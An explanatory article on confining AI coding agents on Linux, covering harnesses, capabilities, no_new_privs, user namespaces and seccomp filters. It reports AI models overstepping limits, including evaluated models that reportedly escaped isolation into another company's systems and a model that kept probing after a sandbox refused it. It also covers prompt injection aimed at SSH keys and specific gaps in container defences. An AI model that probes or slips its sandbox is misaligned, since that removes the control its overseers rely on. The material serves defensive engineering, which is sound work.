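# Sandboxing AI systems on Linux: what capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control contribute, and what is left without them

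## What is being confined when an AI system runs in a sandbox?

A sandbox is an environment in which an operating system runs a program with fewer rights than it would otherwise have. Web browsers have long used sandboxes to run code from untrusted sources. Sandboxes now also confine AI systems that write and run code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because nobody knows in advance which shell commands these systems will run on a developer's machine.

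Linux restricts programs through several separate mechanisms in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and manages programs' access to files, devices and network connections. Linux capabilities split the administrator's power into separate privileges, which a process can lose one by one. Seccomp filters limit the requests a process may make to the kernel. Mandatory access control, usually SELinux or AppArmor, applies rules that even a file's owner cannot override. Anyone who claims that an AI system is contained first has to say exactly what is inside the sandbox. Because hosts differ in which mechanisms they offer, they also have to say which ones the claim relies on and how much of it still holds if one is missing.

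### Only processes act

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which cannot open connections or delete anything by itself. A program called the inference server loads the weights into memory, takes in text and computes a continuation, which is also text. Turning that text into actions requires another program, which Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the harness. The harness sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the actions specified in it. A shell or Python interpreter that the harness starts for this purpose is a tool process. A learned system consists of the model and the programs that run it and carry out the actions it specifies.

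*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop step by step. The harness waits for an event, such as a message from the user. It then assembles a prompt from standing instructions, stored memory and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. It appends the reply to a list of messages. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the loop reaches a step limit.

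Sometimes only a small part of the text a model writes can lead to an action. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) train a model whose every reply must match one of two fixed patterns, one for a shell command and one for a final answer. A parser extracts the command and passes only that to the shell, leaving out the plan the model writes beside it. A reply that matches neither pattern runs nothing.

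A sandbox could confine the inference server, the harness or the tool processes, and these may run on different machines. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex's model runs in the cloud while its harness runs on the developer's laptop, by default with all of the developer's permissions. Joshi notes that a harness may run its file tools within its own process instead of starting a child process. A sandbox around the shell then doesn't restrict edits made with those tools.

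### What Linux checks without a sandbox

A process reaches the world outside its own memory mainly through system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things such as open a file or start another program. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes them as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Each process also has a user ID, a number that identifies the person or service it runs as. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual page on process credentials, the kernel uses the "effective" user ID to determine permissions for shared resources. Each file has an owner and a group, with separate permissions to read, write and execute for the owner, the group and everyone else. The kernel skips most of these permission checks for user ID 0, which belongs to root, the administrator.

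Ordinary permissions protect users from one another but do little to protect a user from programs they start. A tool process inherits the developer's user ID, so it can read whatever the developer can read.

Linux can also separate processes with namespaces, which give a group of processes its own view of files, processes, users or the network. A process in a new, empty network namespace has no route to the outside. A control group, or cgroup, limits the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group may use. A container combines namespaces and cgroups with its own tree of files, but its processes still call the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine runs its own kernel. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a working set-up for coding agents in which the agent runs as user 1001 in a user namespace, on a read-only file system, with no Linux capabilities. A flag prevents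 the agent from gaining privileges later, and it is limited to 200 processes and a fixed amount of memory and processor time.

### Where the boundary goes

The narrowest option is to sandbox each command. In Codex, the operating system launches the command with reduced permissions, which every descendant process inherits. Claude Code has a similar sandbox for its shell tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, this sandbox doesn't cover built-in file tools, hooks (commands that the harness runs at set events) or MCP servers (helper programs that offer the model extra tools), which all run directly on the host. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended runs.

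The kernel has to be involved because it is not enough for the harness to inspect each command before running it. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, once control passes to a subprocess, the application can no longer see or control it. A harness that approves a test runner has therefore approved whatever the test runner starts. Asking the developer to approve each command has the same problem, and NVIDIA adds that people start approving commands out of habit.

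Wiesen reports that an early Windows prototype of the Codex sandbox limited network access through environment settings that pointed ordinary tools at a dead address. This stopped much normal traffic but was only "advisory", because a program with its own networking code could ignore the settings, with or without intent to evade them. OpenAI replaced it with a separate user account and firewall rules. On Linux too, a restriction that depends on the confined program's cooperation should not count as confinement.

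Sandboxing the whole harness also confines its file tools, hooks and helper programs. But unlike a test run, a harness has to reach the model provider and write its own settings. Anthropic warns that a session able to change certain settings files can leave behind hooks that run unsandboxed at the next launch. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a much stricter design, in which the agent process has no network access and cannot read even its own workspace. Every read and write goes through a broker, a separate process that checks and records it, and so does the agent's connection to its model. Direct reads would be faster, but the policy has to cover reads of sensitive files.

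A sandbox around the inference server protects the weights, other customers' data and the machine that hosts the server. It doesn't restrict a tool process running on the user's laptop. Likewise, as Anthropic points out, a sandbox on the laptop doesn't stop the user's prompts and the files that Claude reads from going to the model provider.

### Mistakes, injected instructions and forbidden means

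How strong the boundary must be depends on why the agent might do harm. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons: the model makes a mistake, someone plants instructions in what it reads, or the model itself acts as an adversary.

An AI system can cause harm by mistake, without any adversary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose shell had hung on a pile of stuck processes. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, and only a timeout stopped the command from running. A barrier against this kind of mistake only has to be in the way, because nobody is looking for a gap in it. Operating systems were long built to roughly that standard. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, complained that designers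 had assumed a benign environment, so their controls could contain accidents and errors but not attacks.

A human attacker can influence the model through injected instructions. The harness puts web pages, source files and tool results into the same list of messages as the developer's request, and the model may follow an instruction found anywhere in that list. NVIDIA regards this as the primary threat to coding agents and lists malicious repositories, pull requests and git histories among the sources. The attacker has time to prepare, and may know of a flaw in a popular sandbox and supply a program that exploits it. But the attacker can't see the results unless data can leave the sandbox. NVIDIA puts network limits first in its list of mandatory controls because they prevent both data theft and remote shells.

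The hardest case is a model that pursues its assigned task by means it has been told not to use. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they met a sandbox restriction, while a newer one, trained for long tasks, often kept trying. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and entered another company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the models were trying to complete their evaluations.

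Such an adversary already has access to the machine. It learns from every refusal, can write new programs for hours, and needs no accomplice. Anderson called the human equivalent the "malicious user", someone who has legitimate access to the machine and may run arbitrary programs on it.

The kernel cannot tell whether a request to open a file came from a slip, a planted comment or a determined search, so a rule that refuses the request refuses it in every case. The cause does affect how robust the code enforcing the rule needs to be. A flaw that takes hours to find hardly matters against a typing error, but it matters a great deal against a program that has hours to look for it. Abdollahi and colleagues take the cautious view that the designer should treat the agent as potentially malicious, because training and injection detectors lower the risk but guarantee nothing. That seems right for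 unattended work, since nobody can know beforehand which of these cases will arise in a session.

### What a containment argument looks like

A containment argument is a stated claim about what a confined system cannot do, together with the assumptions and evidence on which the claim rests. Su and Wen offer a compact one. Let P be the process that runs the model's command, along with all its descendants. Let W be the working directory for the task and P_ro a fixed set of system paths that P may read and execute but not change. For every command that passes a preliminary filter, the sandbox guarantees:

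- writes(P) ⊆ W: everything P writes lies inside the working directory.
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ P_ro: everything P reads lies in the working directory or the read-only paths.
- net(P) = ∅: P has no network access.
- wall(P) ≤ T_wall: P runs no longer than a set time, which was ten seconds in the experiments.

Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process restrict itself, enforces the two lines about files. A new network namespace removes network access, and a watchdog process outside the sandbox kills everything when time runs out. The preliminary filter rejects commands that match patterns for recursive deletion or for processes that copy themselves endlessly, which would do damage even within W.

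This specification is useful because it can be refuted. A single file that P writes outside W would disprove writes(P) ⊆ W, whereas "the agent runs in a sandbox" is hard to refute. But the specification is narrower than it looks, because P covers only one process and its descendants. A write that an unrelated service performs at P's request therefore does not count as a breach. The specification also does not define an adversary, and its largest assumption is that the kernel underneath P works correctly.

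Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, runs the agent in one virtual machine and the program that checks its file and network requests in another, with hardware keeping their memory apart. They assume that an adversary may control everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel, and may have the host's help. They trust the hardware, its firmware and the checking machine. Under these assumptions, the policy still governs file and network requests, and the agent cannot directly read credentials held in the checking machine or alter the logs. The claim does not cover physical attacks, denial of service or misuse of remote services that the policy permits. It still holds if the agent's kernel is compromised, whereas Su and Wen's claim depends entirely on the kernel. Airlock reduced socket throughput by 51 to 70 percent in the prototype.

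Evidence that a system is secure is hard to get. Anderson considered "tiger teams", groups assigned to break into a system, and observed that if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown. No known team had failed. The panel wanted a checker whose design people could reason about. It called the idea a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device with a list of what is authorised. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the comparing.

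- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the checker is no longer subject to it.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces an entry from the US government's catalogue of security controls, has the same requirements in almost the same words half a century later.

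Agents often fail to protect their file-access checks from tampering. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that each enforces file access at the same privilege level at which it processes input, so anything that subverts the input handling could also subvert the check. Moving the check into the kernel fixes this. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* is a serious attempt to check every file access.

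Linux does badly on size. Anderson judged GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too big to verify. The Linux source runs to tens of millions of lines. Much of that is drivers that a given machine never loads, but the rest is still far too large to analyze completely. A sandbox on an ordinary Linux kernel can reduce how much of the kernel a confined process reaches, but it cannot meet the size requirement.

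### A failing test in /work

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project stored at /work. The harness starts a shell under the developer's user ID, and this tool process attempts four actions unrelated to the repair. In the table, W stands for /work.

| Attempt | Result with no sandbox | Line of the guarantee it would break |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Read an SSH key in the home directory | Succeeds, because the developer may read the key | reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ P_ro |
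| (b) Write to a shell startup file | Succeeds, and the developer's next shell runs the added lines | writes(P) ⊆ W |
| (c) Connect to an unknown host | Succeeds unless a firewall intervenes | net(P) = ∅ |
| (d) Call a rarely used kernel interface that contains a flaw | Reaches the flawed code | None |

An SSH key lets its holder log in to other machines, and NVIDIA considers the directory that holds these keys a major target. Any of the three sources of harm could explain attempt (a). The model may have made a mistake while trying to download a private library, it may have followed an instruction to fetch the key in a comment in the test file, or it may have found a repository locked and looked for a way to get access.

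Codex's default settings give only partial protection. They let commands read files almost anywhere but write only in the workspace, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that the network stays off unless the user enables it. Under these settings, attempts (b) and (c) fail but attempt (a) succeeds. The tool process cannot send the key anywhere itself, but the harness returns tool output to the model, so the text of the key may leave the laptop in the next request to the provider. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the user trusts the provider. NVIDIA lists blocking reads outside the workspace as recommended and blocking writes there as mandatory.

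Attempt (d) need not touch a forbidden file or open a connection, so it can comply with Su and Wen's whole guarantee when it happens. But if the flaw lets the process run its own code inside the kernel, the whole guarantee fails, because the kernel enforces it. Rules about files and networks can't prevent this. Preventing it requires either blocking the process's access to the interface entirely or giving the process a kernel that is not the developer's.

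## What do Linux capabilities take away from a process?

Reeves, Tian and colleagues report in *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes* that 58 percent of containers run their programs as root. With root's full power, an agent's shell could load new code into the kernel or reset the machine's clock. Linux divides that power into capabilities, so the shell can run as root without the capabilities needed for either action.

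The manual page *capabilities(7)* lists 41 capabilities in its October 2025 version. CAP_SYS_TIME lets a process set the clock, CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load kernel code, and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets it ignore the read, write and execute permissions on files. When a process attempts a privileged operation, the kernel checks whether the process has the matching capability. A web server that needs a port number below 1024 can therefore run with CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE alone, and an attacker who takes over the server gets that privilege but not the other 40.

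A root process without capabilities still has more power than an ordinary user's process, because some of root's power comes from its user ID. *Linux containers in 500 lines of code*, a walkthrough of a minimal container program, points out that after dropping its capabilities, user ID 0 can still write to parts of /proc, where the kernel exposes some of its settings as files. Root also owns most system files, and an owner needs no capability to change a file.

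### Five sets and the rule that updates them

Capabilities belong to threads, the separate lines of execution within a process. Each thread has five sets of them.

- **Effective:** the capabilities that the kernel consults when it checks a request.
- **Permitted:** the upper limit on the effective set. A thread can switch a permitted capability on and off, but once it drops one from this set, it can regain it only by running a program that grants it.
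- **Inheritable:** capabilities that survive the start of a new program, but take effect there only if the program's file also lists them as inheritable.
- **Bounding:** a limit on what a program's file can grant. A thread that holds CAP_SETPCAP can remove capabilities from this set, and nothing can put them back.
- **Ambient:** capabilities that a thread keeps when it runs an ordinary program. Each must also be permitted and inheritable.

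A child process starts with copies of its parent's sets. The kernel recomputes them when the process calls execve, the system call that replaces the program it is running with another. The new program's file may carry a permitted set, an inheritable set and a single "effective" bit. Let P be a set before the call, P′ the same set afterwards, and F a set attached to the file. The rule in *capabilities(7)* is then:

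- P′(ambient) = ∅ if the file has capabilities or a setuid or setgid mark; otherwise P(ambient).
- P′(permitted) = P′(ambient) ∪ (F(inheritable) ∩ P(inheritable)) ∪ (P(bounding) ∩ F(permitted)).
- P′(effective) = P′(permitted) if the file's effective bit is on; otherwise P′(ambient).
- P′(inheritable) and P′(bounding) stay as they were.

Most program files carry no capabilities, so after execve an ordinary user's process has only its ambient set, which is usually empty. Hallyn (2012), in a comment on *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counts this as an advantage over running a program as root, because an attacker who tricks a program with one capability into starting a shell gets a shell without that capability. The ambient set, added three years later, is a deliberate exception for programs that need to pass privileges to their helpers.

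If the process's real or effective user ID is 0 (root), the kernel treats the file as if it carried every capability and had its effective bit set. The rule then reduces to P′(permitted) = P(inheritable) ∪ P(bounding), and the new effective set equals the new permitted set.

This also applies to setuid-root programs. A setuid program runs with the user ID of the file's owner, whoever starts it, which is how sudo, owned by root, can run an administrator's command for an ordinary user. The exception is a setuid-root file that has its own capabilities, which grants an ordinary user only those capabilities.

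### Docker's fourteen capabilities

Docker, a widely used container system, removes every capability not on a fixed list. Project Atomic (2016) started a Docker container as root and found the same 14 capabilities in its permitted, effective and bounding sets. Seven concern files (chown, dac_override, fowner, fsetid, mknod, setfcap and sys_chroot), three concern a process's identity and privileges (setuid, setgid and setpcap), and two concern the network (net_raw and net_bind_service). The other two let a process signal other users' processes (kill) and write to the kernel's audit log (audit_write). D denotes the full set of 14.

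When root in the container runs a program, P′(permitted) = P(inheritable) ∪ D. The inheritable set in that test was also D, so the result is D, as it would be with an empty inheritable set. Every program that the container's root starts therefore has these 14 capabilities, and no program file can add another. The 27 missing capabilities include those for loading kernel code, setting the clock, changing network configuration and inspecting arbitrary processes.

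Fourteen capabilities are still a lot for a shell that edits source code. With dac_override, it can read and write files in the container's tree regardless of their permissions, including files in a host directory that the user has shared with the container. With setuid, it can switch to any user ID the container allows. Docker's documentation lists raw network sockets, new device files and changes of file ownership among the things a container's root can be denied, but the default list includes the capabilities for all three (net_raw, mknod and chown). Docker recommends removing every capability a program does not need. According to Red Hat, the specification for runc, the program that launches Docker's containers, keeps only three: audit_write, kill and net_bind_service.

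A capability can be more dangerous than its name suggests. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH sounds like a read-only version of CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, but it also permits a system call that opens files without using their paths. *Linux containers in 500 lines of code* recounts that in 2014 Sebastian Krahmer wrote a program that used this call to read arbitrary system files from inside a Docker container. The program did not work with CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE alone.

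Docker's option to drop all capabilities empties every capability set, including the bounding and inheritable sets. For a root process, the rule then gives P′(permitted) = ∅ ∪ ∅ = ∅. The process keeps user ID 0, but no program it runs can give it a capability. Both sets must be emptied because the bounding set limits only what a file grants through its permitted set. If a capability stayed in the process's inheritable set, the process could regain it by running a file that has the same capability in its own inheritable set.

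Running as an ordinary user is not a substitute for dropping capabilities. When Project Atomic repeated its test as user 3267 with Docker's defaults, the permitted and effective sets were empty, but the bounding set still contained the 14 default capabilities. If the container's image includes a setuid-root program, user 3267 can run it, and the kernel gives that program all 14. The user doesn't control how the program uses them, but could gain that control through a flaw in the program.

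### Closing the setuid route with no_new_privs

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, a process that has set the no_new_privs flag cannot use execve to gain new privileges. When such a process runs a program, the kernel ignores the file's setuid and setgid bits and adds none of the file's capabilities to the permitted set. Every child process inherits the flag, and no process can unset it.

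The table compares what happens when a process in a container runs a setuid-root program that has no capabilities of its own.

| Process | Capabilities before | Bounding set | After running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root, Docker's defaults | 14 | 14 | User ID 0, 14 capabilities |
| Root, all dropped | None | Empty | User ID 0, no capabilities |
| User 3267, Docker's defaults | None | 14 | User ID 0, 14 capabilities |
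| User 3267, all dropped | None | Empty | User ID 0, no capabilities |
| User 3267, Docker's defaults and no_new_privs | None | 14 | User ID 3267, no capabilities |

The fourth row shows why an empty bounding set is not quite enough. The program gains no capabilities, but it becomes root and so owns root's files. With no_new_privs, the user ID doesn't change either. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* combines an ordinary user ID, no capabilities and no_new_privs in its example of a hardened container.

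The no_new_privs flag is also easier to apply. Any process can set it, whereas shrinking the bounding set requires CAP_SETPCAP, which a harness running under a developer's account doesn't have. However, once the flag is set, the agent can't use sudo, even to install system packages that the developer would have allowed.

The no_new_privs flag only stops a process from gaining privileges through execve. A process that already holds CAP_SETUID can still change its user ID with a direct system call, and any process can still receive an open file from another process through a socket. The Linux kernel documentation warns that the flag may also stop a mandatory access control system from tightening its rules when a new program starts, so a launcher that sets it too early can weaken the sandbox.

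### Why CAP_SYS_ADMIN is nearly root

Dividing root's power helps only if the parts are small, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN is so broad that *capabilities(7)* says it can plausibly be called "the new root". It covers mounting file systems, joining other namespaces, setting disk quotas and administering many device drivers, among dozens of other operations.

Kerrisk (2012), in the LWN article *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted how often the kernel's source code referred to each capability. In Linux 3.2, CAP_SYS_ADMIN accounted for 451 of 1,167 uses, or about 39 percent. Device drivers and code for unusual processors might have inflated that share, but without them it was still 30 percent (167 of 552). The comparable share in Linux 2.2, when capabilities first appeared, was 16 percent. An update in the article's comments put the overall share at just over 45 percent for Linux 5.2 in 2019.

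Kerrisk blames kernel development practices for the number of operations that require CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Nobody was in overall charge of assigning capabilities to new features, and developers who were unsure which to choose could always pick the one that sounded like system administration. As a result, legitimate programs often need CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which is bad for sandboxes because a process that has it can obtain all the other capabilities in several ways.

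Kernel developers have since moved some of CAP_SYS_ADMIN's functions into narrower capabilities: CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON in Linux 5.8, and CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE in 5.9. A monitoring tool can now run with CAP_PERFMON alone. But CAP_SYS_ADMIN still permits everything it did before the split, because older programs depend on it. The new capabilities therefore reduce a process's privileges only when they are granted in place of CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

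Some of Kerrisk's readers doubted that splitting capabilities further would help. Dividing one capability into ten does little to stop an attacker if each of the ten still leads to full root, and capabilities other than CAP_SYS_ADMIN lead there too. One reader preferred to put new features under CAP_SYS_ADMIN so that a kernel update would not unexpectedly give existing containers new powers. Another used capabilities mainly to stop a program from accidentally using a privilege it shouldn't have, even if the program could get that privilege by trying. This is a reasonable defence against an agent's mistakes, but anyone arguing that a sandbox can contain a determined adversary should treat a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN over the host as root.

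### An empty set and the failing test

The agent repairing the test in /work runs under the developer's user ID, outside any container. Its permitted and effective capability sets are normally already empty, so dropping all capabilities would only take away those it might gain through a program such as sudo.

Reading the developer's SSH key (attempt a) and adding lines to a shell startup file (attempt b) both succeed with an empty capability set because the developer owns the files. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE would matter only if the files' permissions denied access. Making an ordinary connection to an unknown host (attempt c) also succeeds, because it requires neither CAP_NET_RAW, which lets a process build its own network packets, nor CAP_NET_ADMIN, which lets it change a firewall. Putting the agent in a container can stop all three attempts, but through the container's separate file tree and network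 rather than through dropped capabilities. Anthropic therefore warns against giving a container access to directories that hold credentials, even if the container has dropped every capability.

This surprises people who know the word "capability" from another branch of computer security, where an object capability is a reference to one particular object that carries the right to use it in certain ways. Capsicum, a sandboxing framework in FreeBSD, builds on this idea. Once a process enters capability mode, it can no longer open a file by its full path or connect to an address of its choice. It can use only the files, directories and connections that it already holds or that another process passes to it, each with its own list of permitted operations. A shell that held only /work and the system's program directories would fail at attempts (a), (b) and (c).

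A Linux capability isn't tied to a specific object. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, for example, applies to whatever files the process can reach. A process with no Linux capabilities keeps its user's ordinary rights, so one run by a developer can still do everything the developer can do without sudo. Capsicum's capabilities are for specific objects, and a process in its capability mode can't reach any files without them. In 2012, an LWN reader wanted Linux to adopt Capsicum for this reason, calling it "actual capability based security".

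### A full set inside a user namespace

An empty capability set sometimes blocks attempt (d), the call to a flawed kernel interface. If the interface requires a capability such as CAP_NET_ADMIN, a process without it gets an error before reaching the flaw, but dropping capabilities makes no difference if the interface requires none. User namespaces complicate the check for a required capability, because a process holds its capabilities only in relation to one user namespace.

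A user namespace gives a group of processes its own user IDs and its own capabilities. According to *user_namespaces(7)*, an ordinary process has been able to create one since Linux 3.8, although some distributions now limit this. The creator gets every capability inside the new namespace and none in the one it came from. It can then create other namespaces, such as a network namespace, that belong to its user namespace.

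When a process tries to change the machine's hostname, the kernel checks whether it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns its UTS namespace, which holds the hostname it sees. A process that has created both namespaces passes the check but changes only its own copy of the name. Setting the clock, loading kernel modules and creating device files affect resources that belong to no namespace, so the kernel requires the relevant capability in the initial user namespace, which the host's root user belongs to. Mounting a file system from a disk also requires a capability there. Inside its own namespaces, the process can still mount several other kinds of file system, including temporary ones held in memory and, since Linux 5.11, overlays that combine directories.

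An administrator can use this arrangement to protect a host. Reeves and colleagues studied 59 published vulnerabilities in 11 programs that run containers and found nine public exploits that escaped to the host, all by using some part of the host that had leaked into the container. Mapping the container's root to an ordinary user on the host, who doesn't own the host's files, stopped seven of the nine. This is good evidence that the mapping helps against this kind of flaw, but the study left out flaws in the kernel itself. Docker supports the mapping but leaves it off by default.

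User namespaces also give ordinary users access to kernel code that only root could previously reach. Any process that can create a user namespace can invoke the code for mounting file systems or configuring networks, and a flaw in that code endangers the whole host. *Linux containers in 500 lines of code*, written for Linux 4.7 and 4.8, reports that user namespaces had exposed many bugs that let users gain privileges. It quotes a security guide's observation that these problems often appear on machines that run no containers.

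An empty capability set may therefore not block attempt (d) by the agent in /work, even when the flawed interface requires CAP_NET_ADMIN. If the host lets the tool process create a user namespace, the process can hold CAP_NET_ADMIN there and reach the flawed code. Neither an empty bounding set nor no_new_privs prevents this, because the process gains its capabilities from the system call that creates the namespace, not from execve. To keep the process away from that code, the sandbox has to refuse the system call or the host has to restrict who may create user namespaces.

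## What does a seccomp filter stop, and what can it not see?

Seccomp, short for "secure computing mode", lets a process permanently give up system calls. It stops a call before the kernel begins to carry it out, whereas a missing capability makes the kernel refuse certain operations partway through a call. Most programs use only a fraction of Linux's system calls, and any of the unused ones may contain a flaw. *Seccomp* (Kerrisk, 2025) lists Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH, systemd and Docker among the users of seccomp filters.

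*Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a page in the kernel documentation, states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach, so it helps against attempt (d) in the /work example, the call to a flawed kernel interface, but it is a poor way to protect the developer's SSH key.

### Strict mode and filter mode

In strict mode, the original form of seccomp, a thread may make only four system calls: read, write, _exit and sigreturn, which ends the handling of a signal. If it makes any other call, the kernel kills it. The manual page *seccomp(2)* recommends this mode for number-crunching programs that run untrusted code received through a pipe. Such a program has to open everything it needs before it enters strict mode. A shell can't run in strict mode because it couldn't start any commands.

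Filter mode lets a process supply its own rules as a program in Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a small instruction language first designed for selecting network packets. The kernel runs this program at every system call the process makes. A filter may have up to 4,096 instructions and can only jump forward, so it always finishes.

An ordinary process must set no_new_privs before it installs a filter. Otherwise a user could install a filter that falsely reports success when a setuid program tries to give up root, and the program would keep running as root.

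### One call from start to finish

Suppose the agent's Python interpreter opens a test file. The C library turns the request into the system call openat, places the call's number and arguments in processor registers, and switches to the kernel. Before running openat, the kernel gives the filter a record with four fields:

- **nr**, the number of the system call, which is 257 for openat on 64-bit x86.
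- **arch**, the processor architecture whose calling convention the program used.
- **instruction_pointer**, the address of the machine instruction that made the call.
- **args**, the raw contents of up to six argument registers.

The filter has no access to the process's memory, its user ID or its current directory. It returns a 32-bit value, with a verdict in the upper half and an accompanying number, such as an error code, in the lower half. The table lists the verdicts from strongest to weakest.

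| Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|
| Kill process | The kernel ends the whole process without running the call |
| Kill thread | The kernel ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | The thread receives a signal, which the program may handle, and the call does not run |
| Error | The call fails with the error code in the filter's reply |
| Notify | A supervisor process decides what happens |
| Trace | A debugger attached to the process decides what happens |
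| Log | The kernel records the call and runs it |
| Allow | The kernel runs the call |

A process can have several filters, perhaps one from the container system and another from the harness. The kernel runs all of them, newest first, and applies the most restrictive result. If one filter blocks mount, it stays blocked even if a later filter allows everything.

Child processes inherit their parent's filters, and the filters stay in place when a process starts a new program through execve. An ordinary process can add filters but not remove them, so everything the agent's shell starts has at least the shell's restrictions. A new filter covers only the thread that installs it unless the caller tells the kernel to apply it to the process's other threads. A harness that confines itself after starting several threads could therefore leave some of them unfiltered.

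### A five-line filter

This filter refuses the system calls `mount`, which attaches a file system, and `ptrace`, which lets one process inspect and control another. It also restricts `socket`, which creates an endpoint for communication.

```text
1  if arch is not x86-64:              kill the process
2  if nr has the x32 bit set:          kill the process
3  if nr is mount or ptrace:           fail, "operation not permitted"
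4  if nr is socket and the low half of args[0] is not
      AF_UNIX, AF_INET or AF_INET6:    fail, "address family not supported"
5  otherwise:                          allow
```

**Line 1** checks the architecture first because the meaning of a call number depends on it. Most 64-bit x86 kernels also accept calls in the older 32-bit convention, which numbers them differently. Mount is 165 in the 64-bit numbering and 21 in the 32-bit one, so a filter that blocked 165 without checking the architecture would still allow the 32-bit mount call. Line 1 also stops all 32-bit programs from running, which is acceptable for most coding tasks.

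**Line 2** deals with x32, another convention with the same arch value as ordinary 64-bit calls. Only one bit in the call number distinguishes the two. Without this line, a program could set that bit and line 3 would no longer match the number. Kernels older than Linux 5.4 also mishandled numbers 512 to 547, so a filter for those kernels must refuse that range too.

Line 3 returns an error instead of killing the process, so a program that tries to mount something can report the failure and continue. Refusing ptrace means the agent can't use a debugger, but the refusal is essential on kernels older than 4.8, because they don't rerun the filter after a debugger alters a call.

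**Line 4** works because the first argument of socket is a plain number, the address family. AF_UNIX covers communication within one machine, and AF_INET and AF_INET6 cover the internet. The rule compares only the low half of the register because the kernel ignores the rest. If a rule compared the whole register against a list of forbidden families, a forbidden value with stray bits in the upper half could fail to match and get through. With a list of permitted families, the same mistake would only block a legitimate call.

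Attempt (c), the connection to an unknown host, still succeeds under line 4, because it uses an ordinary internet socket. Removing AF_INET and AF_INET6 from the list would stop the tool process from creating any internet socket, including one for downloading a package. The filter can't permit one host and refuse another, because the destination address is in memory that the filter can't read.

**Line 5** allows everything else, including system calls that future kernels may add.

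A real filter expresses these rules as loads, comparisons and jumps. The example in *seccomp(2)* needs eight instructions to check the architecture and refuse one call. The manual page applies the filter to whoami, a command that prints the user's name. If the filter refuses execve, the command never starts. If it refuses write, the command starts but prints nothing. If it refuses preadv, the command works normally because it never uses that call.

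### Why a filter cannot protect the SSH key

The openat system call takes a directory, the memory address where the file's path begins, a set of flags and the permissions for any new file. The filter receives the address but can't read the text stored there, so it can't distinguish an openat call for /work/test.py from one for the SSH key in the developer's home directory.

The flags are plain numbers, so a filter could refuse every openat call that opens a file for writing. That would stop attempt (b), the change to the shell startup file, but it would also block the repair of the failing test. The filter could stop attempt (a), reading the key, only by refusing openat and similar calls altogether, and then Python could not load its own libraries.

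Kernel developers left out the ability to follow pointers because a program can change its memory between the check and the use. Imagine that filters could read paths, and that a confined process has two threads sharing the same memory:

1. Thread A calls openat with the path /work/test.py.
2. The filter reads the path and allows the call.
3. Thread B overwrites the path in memory.
4. The kernel reads the path to open the file, and finds the new one.

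This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Register values aren't vulnerable to it, because the kernel saves them when the call begins and no other thread can alter the saved copy.

This limit matters more as new system calls put arguments where seccomp can't read them. LWN points to clone3, which creates processes, and openat2, which opens files. Both take some of their important arguments in a structure in memory, which makes it easy to add options later. A filter can examine the flags of the older clone call and refuse a request for a new namespace, but it can't do this with clone3 because the flags are inside the structure.

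Gravi and Berrangé (2021) explain in *seccomp*, a change to Docker's default filter, that programs gave up and could not start threads when the filter refused clone3 with "operation not permitted". The changed filter returns "function not implemented", as an older kernel without clone3 would, so programs fall back to clone, whose flags the filter can check.

Blocking new system calls also has a drawback. *seccomp filtering for struct pointers* (Sarai, 2024) proposed extending seccomp to structures passed by pointer, partly because existing filters keep systemd and other system programs from using openat2's controls on how the kernel resolves a path. According to the current kernel documentation, filters still cannot follow pointers.

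### One number, many operations

A few system calls bundle many operations. Socketcall, a leftover from 32-bit systems, can create a socket, connect it or send data through it. A filter can detect an attempt to create a socket because the operation's code is in a register. But the address family is in memory, which the filter can't read, so it can't apply a rule like line 4 above.

Docker has had this problem more than once. Cormack's *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* withdrew an earlier limit on address families because programs could get around it through socketcall. Its commit message advises users who need the limit to block all 32-bit calls, as line 1 of the example filter does. Docker (2026) later blocked socketcall entirely in response to a kernel flaw, but reversed the change when many 32-bit programs lost their network connections.

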